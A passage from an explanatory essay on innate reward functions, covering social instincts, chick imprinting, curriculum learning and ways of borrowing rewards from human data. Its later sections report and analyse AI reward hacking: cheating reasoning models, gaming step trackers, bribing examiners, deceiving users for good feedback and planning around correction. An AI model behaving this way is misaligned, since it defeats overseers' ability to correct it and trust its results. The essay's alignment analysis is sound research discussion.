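where *p* is how pleased the other person seems, *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and *a* is her level of arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. With made-up numbers, a colleague she likes (*f* = 0.5) who is displeased (*p* = −1) in a tense moment (*a* = 4) produces a reward of −2. The same frown from a friendly neighbour over the fence (*a* = 0.5) costs her only 0.25. If a rival looks equally unhappy (*f* = −0.5, *a* = 4), she earns +2, which is schadenfreude. Byrnes doesn't think the real effect is quite this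 neat, because very high arousal can be unpleasant by itself.

The rule describes compassion and spite, and Byrnes thinks it also explains why people want approval. The innate detectors respond strongly to eye contact, to a face turning towards you, and to a voice saying "hey". At those moments the other person is almost always thinking about you. The circuit is therefore mostly active when the other person is pleased or displeased with you, so you learn to want people to be pleased with you in particular. Marblestone gave the example of fearing that Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher whose ideas he was explaining, might hear the interview and be annoyed. An assessor could respond to the thought of LeCun even though he wasn't in the room.

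In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes considers the innate detectors and the assessors rock-solid, is fairly confident about the role of attention, and calls the circuit for compassion and spite speculative and "oversimplified at best". He can only guess where in the hypothalamus the neurons for "person", "friend" and "enemy" might be. He thinks how someone comes to count as a friend depends mostly on other instincts, which he hasn't worked out.

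His evidence for the social circuit comes largely from everyday experience, which is a weak test. He used to think that people want admiration mainly from those they admire. He now thinks they want it from anyone whose reactions seem important, such as a boss they only mildly like, because this fits experience better. The change may well be an improvement, but a theory he can adjust to fit what people already know about themselves needs a different kind of test. He has proposed one, which is to find the brainstem's face detector, trace where its connections lead, and study each of those places as a candidate for the "person" signal.

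### What the evidence from animals and models covers

In Asterisk, Marblestone collects findings that fit the theory, and each of them bears on a different part.

Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) built a computer model of how infants might learn to recognise hands. As Marblestone describes it, the model starts with a simple innate cue for one object making another move. The model labels whatever seems to cause the movement a "hand". Once it can recognise hands, it can work out where someone is looking by using an innate face detector and assuming that people tend to look at hands. This is good support for the idea that a crude cue can teach a learner a much more complicated concept, but it doesn't show that infants learn this way. It also doesn't show how a learner could come to want things, because the model learns only to recognise them.

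The songbirds described earlier come closer to wanting. Their dopamine neurons respond to how well a note matches the remembered song of a tutor. No gene could contain that song, so a reward signal can evidently depend on something an animal has learned. Marblestone thinks the bird first builds something like a thought assessor for "my song matches my tutor's" and then uses it to train its singing, but the dopamine signals don't establish that. A flinch assessor learns by predicting an innate reaction, whereas the bird compares a sound with a memory, which it could do without ever having predicted a reaction.

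About 20 kinds of dopamine neuron supply the separate training signals in the fruit fly's mushroom body. They respond to different combinations of the fly's internal state and, to some extent, outside events, and each kind signals to its own compartments. Separate assessors would need this sort of wiring. But Byrnes expects people to have hundreds or even thousands of assessors, and linking a smell to food does not involve anything like a colleague's opinion.

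The mouse circuits for loneliness show that the hypothalamus contains at least one social drive. Marblestone also cites work from David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech, which found that other neurons in the hypothalamus combine a mouse's internal drive with social contact to control mating. These findings support the claim that innate social motives come from the steering subsystem. They don't test how such motives become attached to learned concepts, because a mouse may be able to tell by smell and touch that it has company. Human loneliness seems to depend on more than sensing company, since people can feel lonely at a crowded party.

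Byrnes mentions a rat experiment that comes closer to compassion. Bartal and colleagues (2014) found that rats free other rats from restraints, but only when they feel friendly towards the captive. This seems to fit his friend-or-enemy rule, but he notes that rats might instead make a particular squeak when they are happy and find that squeak rewarding to hear.

All of this makes each part of the theory more plausible, but it doesn't show the parts working together. For a better test, researchers would have to follow one assessor from start to finish and show that an innate reaction trains it, that it later responds to a learned cue the innate detector can't pick up, and that it never learns to respond to that cue if they block the innate reaction. Marblestone told Patel that it is hard to say exactly what the next experiment should be, which he thinks is one reason academics have been slow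 to take up the theory.

### Could simple rewards and general learning be enough?

People may learn to want approval without an innate circuit that rewards it. A baby gets food, warmth and comfort from adults, who usually smile while providing them. The value function learns that a smile predicts good things, just as it learned that the smell of onions predicts dinner. Later, the approval of teachers and employers also leads to good things, so a teenager wants her driving instructor to think well of her. A commenter who shares Turner's view thinks most high-level goals arise like this, from simple innate rewards and the environment. He thinks even sexual desire may need little more than rewards that change with age, and possibly a bias in what people pay attention to.

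This would explain why the desire for approval is so reliable, which impressed Sutskever. Nearly everyone depends on adults in childhood and so would learn to care what other people think.

Byrnes has several reasons to think the desire is innate. Children want admiration from a very young age, even when it gets them nothing. An adult would be more excited to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could help him more. Some psychopaths also seem to lack the desire altogether. The Tom Hanks example is weak, because learned values are only estimates, and admiration from important people often brings benefits. The psychopaths are better evidence, because they also depended on adults as babies. But someone born less sensitive to punishment might learn different values from the same childhood, so this evidence doesn't settle the question.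 The mouse circuits count against the purest form of the rival account, because mice seem to have an innate signal for being alone.

Caring about other people's feelings is harder to explain as a by-product of learning. Sutskever suggested to Patel that empathy emerges because people model others with the same circuits they use to model themselves, since that is the most efficient way. In an early version of his theory, Byrnes also thought that some empathy would arise automatically. The thoughts "his stomach is getting punched" and "my stomach is getting punched" activate some of the same neurons, he reasoned, so watching a punch should make you cringe a little.

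The learning rule in the table would tend to remove the cringe. Each time you watch someone else get punched and feel nothing in your own stomach, the assessor has made an error. It would gradually learn to tell the other person's stomach from yours, as it learned to tell the spider from the cellar. This is why the later version of the theory turns learning off at certain moments. If Byrnes is right, shared circuits aren't enough to sustain empathy, and something else must have evolved to protect it.

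Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, made a related point in a comment on Berg (2021), *Theoretical Neuroscience For Alignment Theory*. A system that learns to predict people well will very likely have to understand what they feel, but it doesn't need to share those feelings to predict accurately. Byrnes added in the same discussion that noticing someone's sadness can lead to sadness or to schadenfreude, and that something has to determine which. General learning could therefore give a machine an excellent understanding of grief without giving it any reason to comfort anyone.

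The commenter who emphasised the older body circuits proposed a middle position in which the cortex learns to predict the body's state, including a racing heart. The thought of an armed stranger would then become linked to fear without any extra wiring. Turner asked what evidence shows that this gives genes access to abstract concepts. Byrnes agrees that the cortex makes such predictions, but he thinks they take the form of unlabelled patterns that innate circuits can't use. In his account, an assessor turns those patterns into one output on a connection that genes can specify. The two accounts differ over the wiring, but in both, innate reactions come first and learned concepts become attached to them later.

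### Why nobody can check the code by itself

A minimal reward function can avoid most of these difficulties, because drives for curiosity and listening to speech don't have to refer to concepts such as "colleague" or "kindness". Grounding is a serious problem when engineers want a human-like reward function, because it has to reward things that no sensor detects.

A human-like reward function might be fairly short. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guessed that describing people's innate reward circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. In Byrnes's sketch, the rule for compassion and spite fits on one line. But that line uses quantities such as how pleased someone seems, which come from assessors that have learned to interpret signals from a particular cortex.

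Two learners with an identical rule for compassion could turn out very differently because of a setting in another part of the system. Byrnes imagines a woman, Phoebe, who hardly reacts to a distant voice or a glimpse of someone at the edge of her vision, but reacts reliably to eye contact. Her compassion circuit is mostly active when people are thinking about her, so she ends up with a strong wish for admiration and not much compassion. Another person might notice everyone nearby but find eye contact so overwhelming that he avoids it. He could end up with ordinary compassion and little interest in admiration, which Byrnes suggests is true of many autistic people. Byrnes hasn't tested these explanations, and they may be wrong about people, but they do follow from the design.

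An engineer could test the spider detector on its own by showing it pictures of spiders and centipedes. But she couldn't find out whether the fear would attach to spiders or to cellars until a learner had formed both concepts and spent time in cellars. If she replaced the cortex with a better one that divided the world into different concepts, she would have to run the test again. Unlike evolution, she could copy the learner, inspect the weights in each assessor, and repeat the same upbringing with one setting changed. She would still need the learner, though, and for something like compassion she might have to wait until it had met many people.

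## Can developmental schedules be copied or skipped?

An engineer who repeats an artificial learner's training could keep the same reward function and change only the timing, for example by switching a signal on later or slowing down learning sooner. Either change could affect the goals the learner ends up with.

Suppose a duckling meets the same person 100 times. He brings food to 50 of the meetings, which gives a reward of 1, and nothing to the other 50. After each meeting the duckling updates its estimate of what he is worth:

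*new estimate = old estimate + η × (reward − old estimate)*,

where *η* is the learning rate. The estimate starts at 0, and the table shows where it ends up.

| Learning rate | Food at the first 50 meetings | Food at the last 50 meetings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 for 50 meetings, then 0 | 0.995 | 0 |

With a steady learning rate, recent meetings overwrite earlier ones. The falling rate in the second row gives every meeting equal weight, so the order makes no difference. If learning stops halfway, only the first 50 meetings count. The reward function is the same in all six cases.

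The effect of a signal also depends on what the learner already knows. In Byrnes's theory, the cortex must form the concept of a spider before a flinch can become attached to it. If the flinch assessor stopped learning too early, it might respond only to cruder patterns, such as small dark shapes.

### How a chick learns its mother

A newly hatched chick learns to recognise and follow its mother through filial imprinting, which combines a crude innate preference with a limited period of learning.

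The innate preference specifies a hen only loosely. As the Cambridge zoologist Brian McCabe (2026) explains in *Filial Imprinting*, chicks that have never seen a bird approach a stuffed jungle fowl, mainly because of its head and neck. But they also approach a stuffed duck, or even a polecat, a predator. The preference doesn't appear if the chicks sit quietly in a dark incubator, but the mild stress of handling is enough to trigger it.

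The chick then learns what its own mother looks like, and this learning can start quickly. In one set of experiments, 15 minutes with a rotating, lit-up red box or blue cylinder produced a preference that lasted at least two days. An hour of exposure didn't make the preference stronger, but did make it harder to weaken by showing the chick something else. After four 50-minute sessions with a stuffed fowl, chicks could tell it from another fowl with similar plumage.

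A chick's preference for fowl-like objects and its ability to learn by imprinting depend on different parts of the brain. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) describes experiments in which researchers destroyed a small region of the forebrain in chicks. The chicks could no longer imprint on a coloured box, but they still preferred objects that looked like a fowl.

Imprinting usually happens within a day or two of hatching, and a thyroid hormone called T3 helps to control the timing. T3 in the brain peaks around hatching and falls within days unless imprinting raises it again. Chicks aged four to six days normally can't imprint, but according to *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone*, they can about 30 minutes after an injection of T3. The hormone can't keep the period open indefinitely, and McCabe puts the limit at about ten days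 after hatching.

Imprinting can also end the period by itself, because a chick attached to one object avoids others. A computer model by Patrick Bateson and Gabriel Horn shows how this could happen. In the model, seeing an object strengthens the link between that object and approaching it, while links from absent objects weaken by a quarter as much. In a simplified version with made-up starting values, the links for a hen and a ball both start at 50, and each minute with the hen adds 4 to the hen's link and subtracts 1 from the ball's. After ten minutes, the hen's link is at 90 and the ball's is at 40.

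The chick would now need more than ten minutes alone with the ball to reverse its preference, and it is unlikely to stay that long if it can go back to the hen. The chick's choices therefore help end the period, without any clock in its brain. Real chicks can switch to a second object if experimenters keep them with it long enough, though McCabe reports that they tend to return to the first one later. So the brain can still learn after the chick would normally have stopped looking for a mother.

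The innate preference has a schedule too. In *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3* (2021), Lorenzi, Lemaire and colleagues showed chicks two red circles, one that moved at a steady speed and one that sped up and slowed down, as an animal might. Chicks preferred the circle that changed speed on the first day after hatching, but had no preference by the third day.

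Blocking T3 production removed the preference on the first day. Injecting T3 on the third day restored it in females but not in males. Even an injection without the hormone made the older females prefer the steady circle, so the stress of being injected makes this result harder to interpret. Lorenzi and colleagues suggest a plausible reason for one hormone to control both processes. If the brain became ready to imprint again without the preference for animals, the chick might attach itself to something useless.

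### When should curiosity stop?

Engineers can produce something like imprinting with a much simpler schedule. In *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, Lee, Wood and Wood (2021) put ten virtual chicks in a large white room. The chicks saw only raw images, and their reward came from curiosity, minus a small penalty for moving. The learning rate fell linearly from 0.001 to 0 during training. The researchers then tested the chicks without further learning.

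The score was the distance from each chick to its nearest neighbour, divided by the distance expected if the chicks were scattered at random. The trained chicks scored 0.22, so they stayed close together. In a more realistic field with grass and trees, chicks that had grown up together scored 0.40, while chicks that had grown up alone scored 1.19. In another experiment, a chick that grew up with a single moving object later preferred it to objects of a different colour or shape.

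Even a curiosity reward can make a chick prefer what it already knows. During training, the other chicks were the least predictable things in the room, so approaching them earned the most reward, and the habit remained when learning stopped. Lee and colleagues say that if learning continued, the chicks would keep looking for unpredictable experiences instead. None of their five experiments kept learning on to test this, but it follows from how the reward works. The same reward could therefore lead a chick to stay with its companions or to leave them, depending on when learning stops.

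*Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2024) reports similar results with virtual fish. The researchers tried four kinds of curiosity reward, and all four made the fish group together. Most of the virtual fish also spent nearly all their time near fish of the colour they grew up with, whereas real zebrafish spent about 62 per cent of theirs. When the researchers cut the strength of the reward from 1 to 0.001, the virtual fish's preference for the familiar colour weakened.

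McGraw and colleagues conclude that evolution didn't need to invent special learning mechanisms for social behaviour. Their results show that grouping may not require such mechanisms, but real chicks have an innate preference for faces and animal-like movement. The virtual animals also stopped learning altogether, while a real chick that has learned to recognise its mother still has to learn where to find food. An engineer who wanted a system to stop learning one thing and keep learning others would have to give different parts of it different schedules.

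### Marblestone's curriculum and Byrnes's switches

Marblestone thinks evolution produced a curriculum of such schedules for different parts of the brain. He told Patel that evolution could encode knowledge about what a brain should learn and when, because it had been through repeated successes and failures. In Asterisk, he gives imprinting as an example and says the steering subsystem controls both what the brain learns and when.

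Imprinting supports the idea that evolution can determine when an animal learns something. But Marblestone's hypothesis requires a series of lessons, many building on earlier ones, and a chick's attachment to its mother doesn't show that human intelligence depends on such a series.

Byrnes's approach would need a much shorter schedule, with curiosity turned on at the start and off later. He thinks a drive to pay attention to people and language may also be needed only early in training, if at all.

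Even with this schedule, the timing has to be roughly right. If an engineer turns curiosity off too early, the system may not yet have learned to look for information. If she leaves it on, the system may waste time on new but useless things, though that would probably be a smaller problem and she could see it happening.

### Does it help to teach language models in order?

The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train language models on roughly as much language as a child might encounter. Its main tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) lists many ways teams have tried to put easier material first, including sorting by sentence length, by complexity and by variety of vocabulary.

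These attempts have had little success overall. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the most consistent improvements in the first challenge came from changes to the architecture, training objective, text preparation and hyperparameters. Only one curriculum method made a significant difference.

*CLIMB* (2023) reports a more detailed test of three curricula, with 10 million words. The team tried limiting the model's vocabulary at first, changing the order of the text, and changing what the model had to predict. The last comes closest to Marblestone's idea, because it changes the loss function during training. The model sometimes predicted only the class of a missing word, such as noun or verb, instead of the exact word. None of the curricula consistently beat the team's own model without a curriculum, though some gave marginal gains on particular tasks. A better architecture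 and hyperparameters helped much more.

Some later entries with changing schedules have done well. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner of the 10-million-word track for language tasks adjusted which words it hid from the model as training went on. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) names curriculum training as one of three approaches among its top entries. But winning entries differ from their rivals in many ways, so their rankings don't show how much the schedule helped.

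Companies that train large models already use a simple schedule. They usually lower the learning rate during pretraining, and many change the data mixture near the end, for example to include more high-quality text, mathematics and code. If a company saves its best data for the end but the learning rate is already close to zero, the model will learn little from that data, so engineers have a reason to tune the two together. Doing so still only requires them to set a few numbers.

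BabyLM models are too unlike brains to show whether Marblestone is right. They don't select their own training text, and they usually train on the same text several times. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) limits them to about ten passes, partly because children don't get repeated exposure to their input. The limit matters because more passes take more computation, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between training computation and performance. Most of the curricula also changed only the order of the text, whereas Marblestone's hypothesis is about different signals for different brain areas. The results are a good reason to doubt that easy-first ordering will make language models learn like children, but they are weak evidence about a learner with a body and many drives.

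### Letting progress set the timetable

An automatic curriculum chooses the next task based on how well the learner is doing. AlphaZero had one because it played against itself, so its opponent started as a beginner and improved as it did.

The training method that compares five attempts at the same question shows why difficulty matters. If each attempt is simply right or wrong, and the learner has a probability *p* of getting it right, the chance that all five attempts get the same score, and so teach it nothing, is

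*p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵*.

This happens in 77 per cent of groups for a question it answers correctly 5 per cent of the time, but in only 6 per cent for a question it answers correctly half the time. A program can therefore keep choosing questions that the learner gets right about half the time. As the learner improves, those questions become too easy and the program moves on to harder ones, without anyone having to decide in advance when it should.

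Chicks seem to do something similar while they imprint. McCabe describes an experiment in which chicks spent time with a red or yellow object and could then press a pedal to see either colour. After 15 minutes with the object, they pressed to see the new colour, but after an hour they pressed to see the familiar one. A brief preference for something slightly different may help a chick learn what its mother looks like from several angles.

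Automatic curricula could replace much of a fixed timetable for skills such as mathematics or walking, though engineers would still have to supply a range of tasks and a way to measure learning progress. But learning progress is a poor guide to attachment, because a chick that always went wherever it could learn the most would leave its mother once she became predictable.

### A few numbers or a joint search?

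If schedules are just a few adjustable numbers, engineers can probably find them by ordinary tuning. The virtual chicks support this view. Lee and colleagues varied the size of the chicks' neural networks, the sharpness of their vision and the strength of their curiosity, without redesigning the schedule each time. The chicks still grouped together in every case except the one with the weakest curiosity. McGraw and colleagues likewise needed no special schedule for any of their four curiosity rewards.

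However, neither team tested many schedules with many different rewards. Their explanation suggests that schedules and rewards interact, because a curious chick has to stop learning at some point to stay attached. A chick with a direct reward for being near familiar animals might not need to stop. An engineer who changed the reward would therefore have to reconsider the schedule.

If each of four signals has ten possible start times, testing one signal at a time takes 40 trials, while testing every combination takes 10,000. Evolution may have avoided some of this search by using the hormone T3 to time both the chick's innate preference and its learning, so that one change shifts both. Engineers could link signals in the same way. But male and female chicks responded differently to T3, which suggests that the effect of even a shared control can depend on the rest of the system.

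Ordinary tuning and automatic curricula seem like a reasonable approach for a minimal reward function. Engineers can measure whether a system is becoming more capable, and nothing in the BabyLM results or the virtual animal experiments suggests that it needs a long, fixed timetable. A human-like reward function is more likely to need a joint search, because timing can affect both whom a learner becomes attached to and how quickly it learns. The chick experiments are the best evidence for this because they involve real brains, but a chick's bond with its mother is much simpler than human concern for others.

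## Could engineers borrow reward functions from human data too?

Engineers who want a machine to care about people could try to work out the drives behind a bond like the chick's, or they could start from what people have written about how they want to be treated. Advice columns, restaurant reviews, court judgments and letters of apology are full of praise, blame and preferences. If training on human writing can replace innate knowledge, the same writing might also supply a reward function.

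AI companies already turn human preferences into rewards for language models, so engineers can to some extent borrow drives as well as knowledge. It is less clear that a borrowed reward would work for a brain-like learner, because such a learner would depend on reward for almost everything it did.

### How comparisons become a reward

The usual method starts with a pretrained language model and a prompt, such as a request for help with an apology. The model writes two letters, and a person picks the better one. Once engineers have collected many such choices, they train another network, called a reward model, to give any answer a score. If the two letters score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that the person picks the letter with score *a* is

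*P = 1 / (1 + eᵇ⁻ᵃ)*.

Suppose the scores are 1 and 0, which gives the higher-scoring letter a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. The loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's actual choice. It is 0.31 if she picks that letter and 1.31 if she picks the other. Training then raises the score of the letter she chose and lowers the score of the other, with a bigger change when the prediction was wrong.

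The reward model can now stand in for the person. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, so that training maximises

*average score − β × distance from the pretrained model*,

where the distance measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. In the standard version, the best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by *e* to the power of its score divided by *β*, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Say the pretrained model writes a gracious letter 1 per cent of the time, and that letter scores 2 points more than all the others. With *β* at 1, the model will write it about 7 per cent of the time. With *β* at 0.2, it will do so more than 99 per cent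 of the time. But if the pretrained model would never have written the letter, no reward can make it appear.

### Principles and a judge

Human choices are slow to collect, so companies also use a language model as a judge. People write down the principles they want a model to follow, in a document that Anthropic calls a constitution. The model in training writes two answers to a question, for example from a man who asks whether a mole on his arm looks dangerous. The judge receives the question, both answers and some of the principles, and chooses the answer that follows them better. If it gives one answer a probability of 80 per cent, engineers can train a reward model on that probability as they would on human choices. In the formula above, 80 per cent corresponds to a gap of about 1.4 between the two answers' scores.

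A judge can also mark a single answer against a checklist. The list might give 5 points for telling the man to see a doctor, 3 for not claiming to know the diagnosis and 1 for plain language. An answer that tells him in plain language to see a doctor but also says he has cancer gets 6 of the 9 points, a reward of 0.67.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes describes pretraining followed by rewards from human or AI judgments, and then by rewards for answers that a program can check.

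An engineer can write "don't insult people" as a principle for the judge to apply, because the judge learned what insults are during pretraining. Genes can't refer to an insult, so evolution never had this advantage. The judge's borrowed knowledge therefore solves much of the grounding problem for rewards based on written principles.

But even this judge can penalise only the insults it notices, just as Byrnes's programmer can punish only the lies that somebody catches.

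### A caregiver who leaves

People may acquire part of their reward function from others. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, point out that what people find rewarding differs greatly between cultures. They propose that children learn to predict their caregivers' approval and later reward themselves with the prediction. The child would then have something like a reward model trained on a parent's ratings.

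They tested the idea on a learner that moved around a grid of 25 squares with a few obstacles. Each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045, and a caregiver gave the learner a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached a green square. The caregiver left after 6,000 rounds. An ordinary learner soon stopped going to the square, because it was still penalized for each step forward but no longer rewarded for getting there.

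Another learner had trained a network to predict the caregiver's reward. Its total reward was

*r = cost of moving + P × caregiver's reward + (1 − P) × predicted reward*,

where *P* is 1 while the caregiver is there and 0 afterwards. This learner went on reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

The predicted reward also helped in unfamiliar surroundings. After growing up with one obstacle, the learner practised alone with five and did better than a learner that had stopped learning when the caregiver left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner found no significant difference between the learner using predicted reward and one that still received real approval, but they averaged only ten runs, so they could have missed a modest difference.

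In a version with two players, a boulder blocked the other player's path to the square. The caregiver rewarded the learner when the other player reached the square, and the learner kept moving boulders out of the way after the caregiver had gone. If the caregiver had instead praised the learner for moving the boulder, which might seem more natural, the learner would have taken moving boulders to be the goal.

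The method also failed when the learner had too little feedback. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the prediction network on a twelfth of the data and then removed the caregiver. The learner collected more and more predicted reward while reaching the square less often, because it kept walking in a loop for which the network overestimated the reward.

More data fixed this problem in the grid, where doubling the number of rewards cut the network's prediction error about tenfold. But a small grid offers far fewer situations than ordinary life, so a reward model for a machine operating in the real world would probably have many more errors for a learner to find.

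Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also assume what Byrnes and Marblestone want to explain, because they programmed their learner to treat approval as a reward from the start. A child needs some reason to care about her mother's smile before she can use it to learn what else to care about.

### When the learner pushes harder

Walking in circles is harmless, and language models trained too hard against a reward model also tend to fail harmlessly. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes imagines a critic who points out that such a model starts printing "bean bean bean". The penalty for moving away from the pretrained model prevents this and keeps the model useful, so companies have good reason to apply it.

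Byrnes replies that a brain-like learner couldn't rely on the same penalty. A language model already has a huge range of behaviour before anyone rewards it, and the reward acts as "a gentle thumb on the scale". A brain-like learner starts with hardly any useful behaviour, so its reward has to build nearly all of it. If engineers penalised it for moving away from its starting point, it would keep flailing like a newborn. If they let it learn freely, it could become good enough at planning to find and exploit the judge's mistakes.

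This is an argument rather than an experiment, and engineers would have some defences. They could collect the answers that fooled the judge, ask people to correct the marks and retrain the judge, but that only works for answers that don't also fool the people.

Byrnes saw signs of the problem in language models by June 2025. Heavy users reported that new reasoning models, which get more of their training from automatically checked answers, lied and cheated more than earlier models. He assumed companies would fix the bugs that let models pass some training tasks by cheating, but he didn't know whether they could reward success this heavily without encouraging any deception.

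### Opposite rewards, identical actions

Engineers could also use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from what people do instead of asking them to compare answers. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this always needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. The behavioural model in the formula for the two letters is that people usually choose the answer they value more, and make more mistakes when the answers are close in value.

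No simple behavioural model fits people well. Many methods treat mistakes as random, for example, but people often repeat the same mistake. Suppose a man smokes every day and regrets it every night. A method that treats mistakes as random will infer that he values smoking highly, because a random mistake wouldn't happen every day.

Things get worse if engineers try to learn the behavioural model and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call whatever turns someone's rewards into actions her planner. Suppose a woman always orders tea instead of coffee. Both of these lines explain it:

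- *tea = +1, coffee = −1, and she picks the highest reward: tea*
- *tea = −1, coffee = +1, and she picks the lowest reward: tea*

A woman who orders tea may love tea, or she may love coffee and always choose the opposite of what she wants. Watching her in a hundred more cafés wouldn't help us tell which, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves every action the same. She might even have no preferences and a planner that orders tea regardless.

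The difference matters once a machine acts on its conclusion. If it brings tea to the backwards coffee lover, she gets −1 instead of +1, a loss of 2. A machine that tossed a coin would lose 1 on average, whichever drink she preferred. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general proof that, without further assumptions, no strategy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible loss.

A computer program for the backwards coffee lover needs only a couple more minus signs than one for the tea lover, so the tea lover is barely the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a real person, with all her biases spelled out, would be more complicated than a program that merely reproduced her habits. That may be wrong, because the shortest program that predicts what someone does might work by representing what she wants and the mistakes she makes. Even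 then, simplicity would hardly favour her real wants over their exact opposites.

People rule out the backwards coffee lover without thinking about it, since they assume that others mostly try to get what they want and usually mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that engineers have to put such assumptions in, because observation alone can't supply them.

Inferring a reward from behaviour seems harder for smoking than for tea, because an engineer has to decide how much the smoker's regret at night should count against his cigarette in the morning. Anyone who borrows a reward this way has to settle many such questions. According to Skalse and Abate, experiments have confirmed that a wrong behavioural model can produce large errors in the inferred reward, but also that the errors shrink as the model improves. They add that the true reward isn't essential when an engineer only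 wants a machine to imitate someone.

### Adult tastes and innate drives

Even a perfect record of what an adult values would describe her value function, not the innate reward function that helped train it. Chilli activates pain receptors in the mouth, but many people who grew up with spicy food find meals bland without it. A reward model trained on their restaurant reviews would give chilli a high score, although the innate signal is pain.

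If an engineer wants a machine to treat people well, the considered judgments of decent adults look like a better target than innate drives that also produce spite. She could also avoid having to recreate the childhood experiences that help form those judgments.

But people's drives continue to affect them after childhood. When someone meets a situation that nobody has judged before, her own reactions help her form a view, and sometimes make her give up an old one. A model trained to judge by the opinions of 1800 would approve of many things people now condemn. Engineers could keep retraining it on newer opinions, but then it would depend on people for its moral learning. That might be acceptable for a chatbot, but less so for a machine that acts on its own in situations people haven't considered.

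Byrnes would rather find the innate human reward function. He thinks the genome builds compassion and norm-following into it with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of readable code. He expects a good reward function for brain-like AGI to look more like that code than like a model trained as a judge. Nobody knows what the code is yet, though a language model might help researchers guess.

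### Rewards from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) want AI to rely less on human judgment because human raters usually judge an action before anyone has seen its results. Someone who reads a cake recipe can only guess how the cake will taste, so a system trained on her guesses can't discover good recipes that she underrates. Silver and Sutton would instead have someone eat the cake and report how it tasted.

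They call this a grounded reward, because it measures what happened. Exam results, heart rate, profits and carbon dioxide levels could provide one. To show how much experience can add, they point to AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated another 100 million by working with a program that checks proofs.

An agent that pursued a single signal forever wouldn't be much use to someone with other goals. Silver and Sutton therefore propose a reward network that selects and combines signals to suit the user. In a simplified version, someone who wants to get fitter might have an agent with the reward

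*r = w₁ × hours of sleep + w₂ × steps walked − w₃ × resting heart rate*.

The network sets the three weights. If the user complains after two weeks that he is exhausted, the network can put more weight on sleep and less on steps. The agent learns to increase *r*, while the network learns which weights keep the user satisfied. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of independent learning.

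Silver and Sutton think this could also make AI safer. If an agent began to turn everything into paperclips, people would become alarmed, and the network could change the reward before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They admit that this wouldn't guarantee perfect alignment.

Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will learn mostly from experience. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that the plan for its rewards would fail. If the agent is rewarded for steps counted by a wearable tracker, it could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it is rewarded for a Spanish exam result, it could bribe the examiner. With 100 such signals to choose from, the network would be searching what he calls a "100-dimensional snake pit", and changing the weights won't help if every possible combination can go wrong in some such way.

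Rewarding the agent for the user's satisfaction wouldn't avoid this, because the agent could pressure or deceive the user into giving good feedback. Engineers could reward only progress over the next hour, which would give the agent less reason to take control of anything. But Byrnes points out that the agent would also lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

A fitness app with this kind of reward would probably be fine, because someone would notice and correct it if it recommended a paint shaker. Byrnes accepts that engineers can make a lot of progress by watching what an agent does and then adjusting the reward. He expects this to stop working when an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. In their paperclip example, Silver and Sutton assume that people's alarm still reaches the reward network, but they don't explain how to protect this feedback from an agent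 that would gain by controlling it.

They present their idea only as a sketch of one possible approach, without an experiment to support it. Byrnes's request for pseudocode seems fair, though he says he may have misunderstood how the two levels would work.

Grounded feedback is closer to an innate signal than a judge trained on old text is. A user who reports that his headache has gone is describing a change in real pain. But the agent receives only the report. To make the agent care about the headache as well as the report, engineers would still need something like the circuit that Byrnes is looking for.

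### Why do language models behave decently?

Most language models are polite and helpful most of the time, though none has a hypothalamus. This seems to show that engineers can get decent behaviour without evolution's reward function. In 2025, Byrnes largely agreed that the models behave well and thought it implausible that their niceness was merely a front for scheming, but incidents involving deployed agents have since made the evidence less clear.

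Byrnes credits imitation. When the next letter in a language model's pretraining data is "a", the model becomes more likely to write "a" in the same context. Watching other people doesn't affect a person's actions so directly. Someone who sees a man queuing for ice cream learns that there is ice cream at the end of the queue, but she joins it only if she wants some. People do copy each other, but Byrnes thinks they do it because they want to. Someone may take up skateboarding because a friend she admires has started, and lose interest if a person she despises does the same.

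Byrnes illustrates how much pretraining contributes with made-up probabilities of a model writing a correct proof of a difficult mathematical result. The probability might be 10⁻⁵⁰ for an untrained model, 0.1 per cent after pretraining, 1 per cent after rewards from human or AI judgments, and 30 per cent after rewards for checked answers. Pretraining would then have multiplied the probability by 10⁴⁷, and all later training by 300. On this view, a borrowed reward works for language models because it selects among behaviours that mostly came from people. A brain-like learner with no habit of imitation would not have those behaviours to select from.

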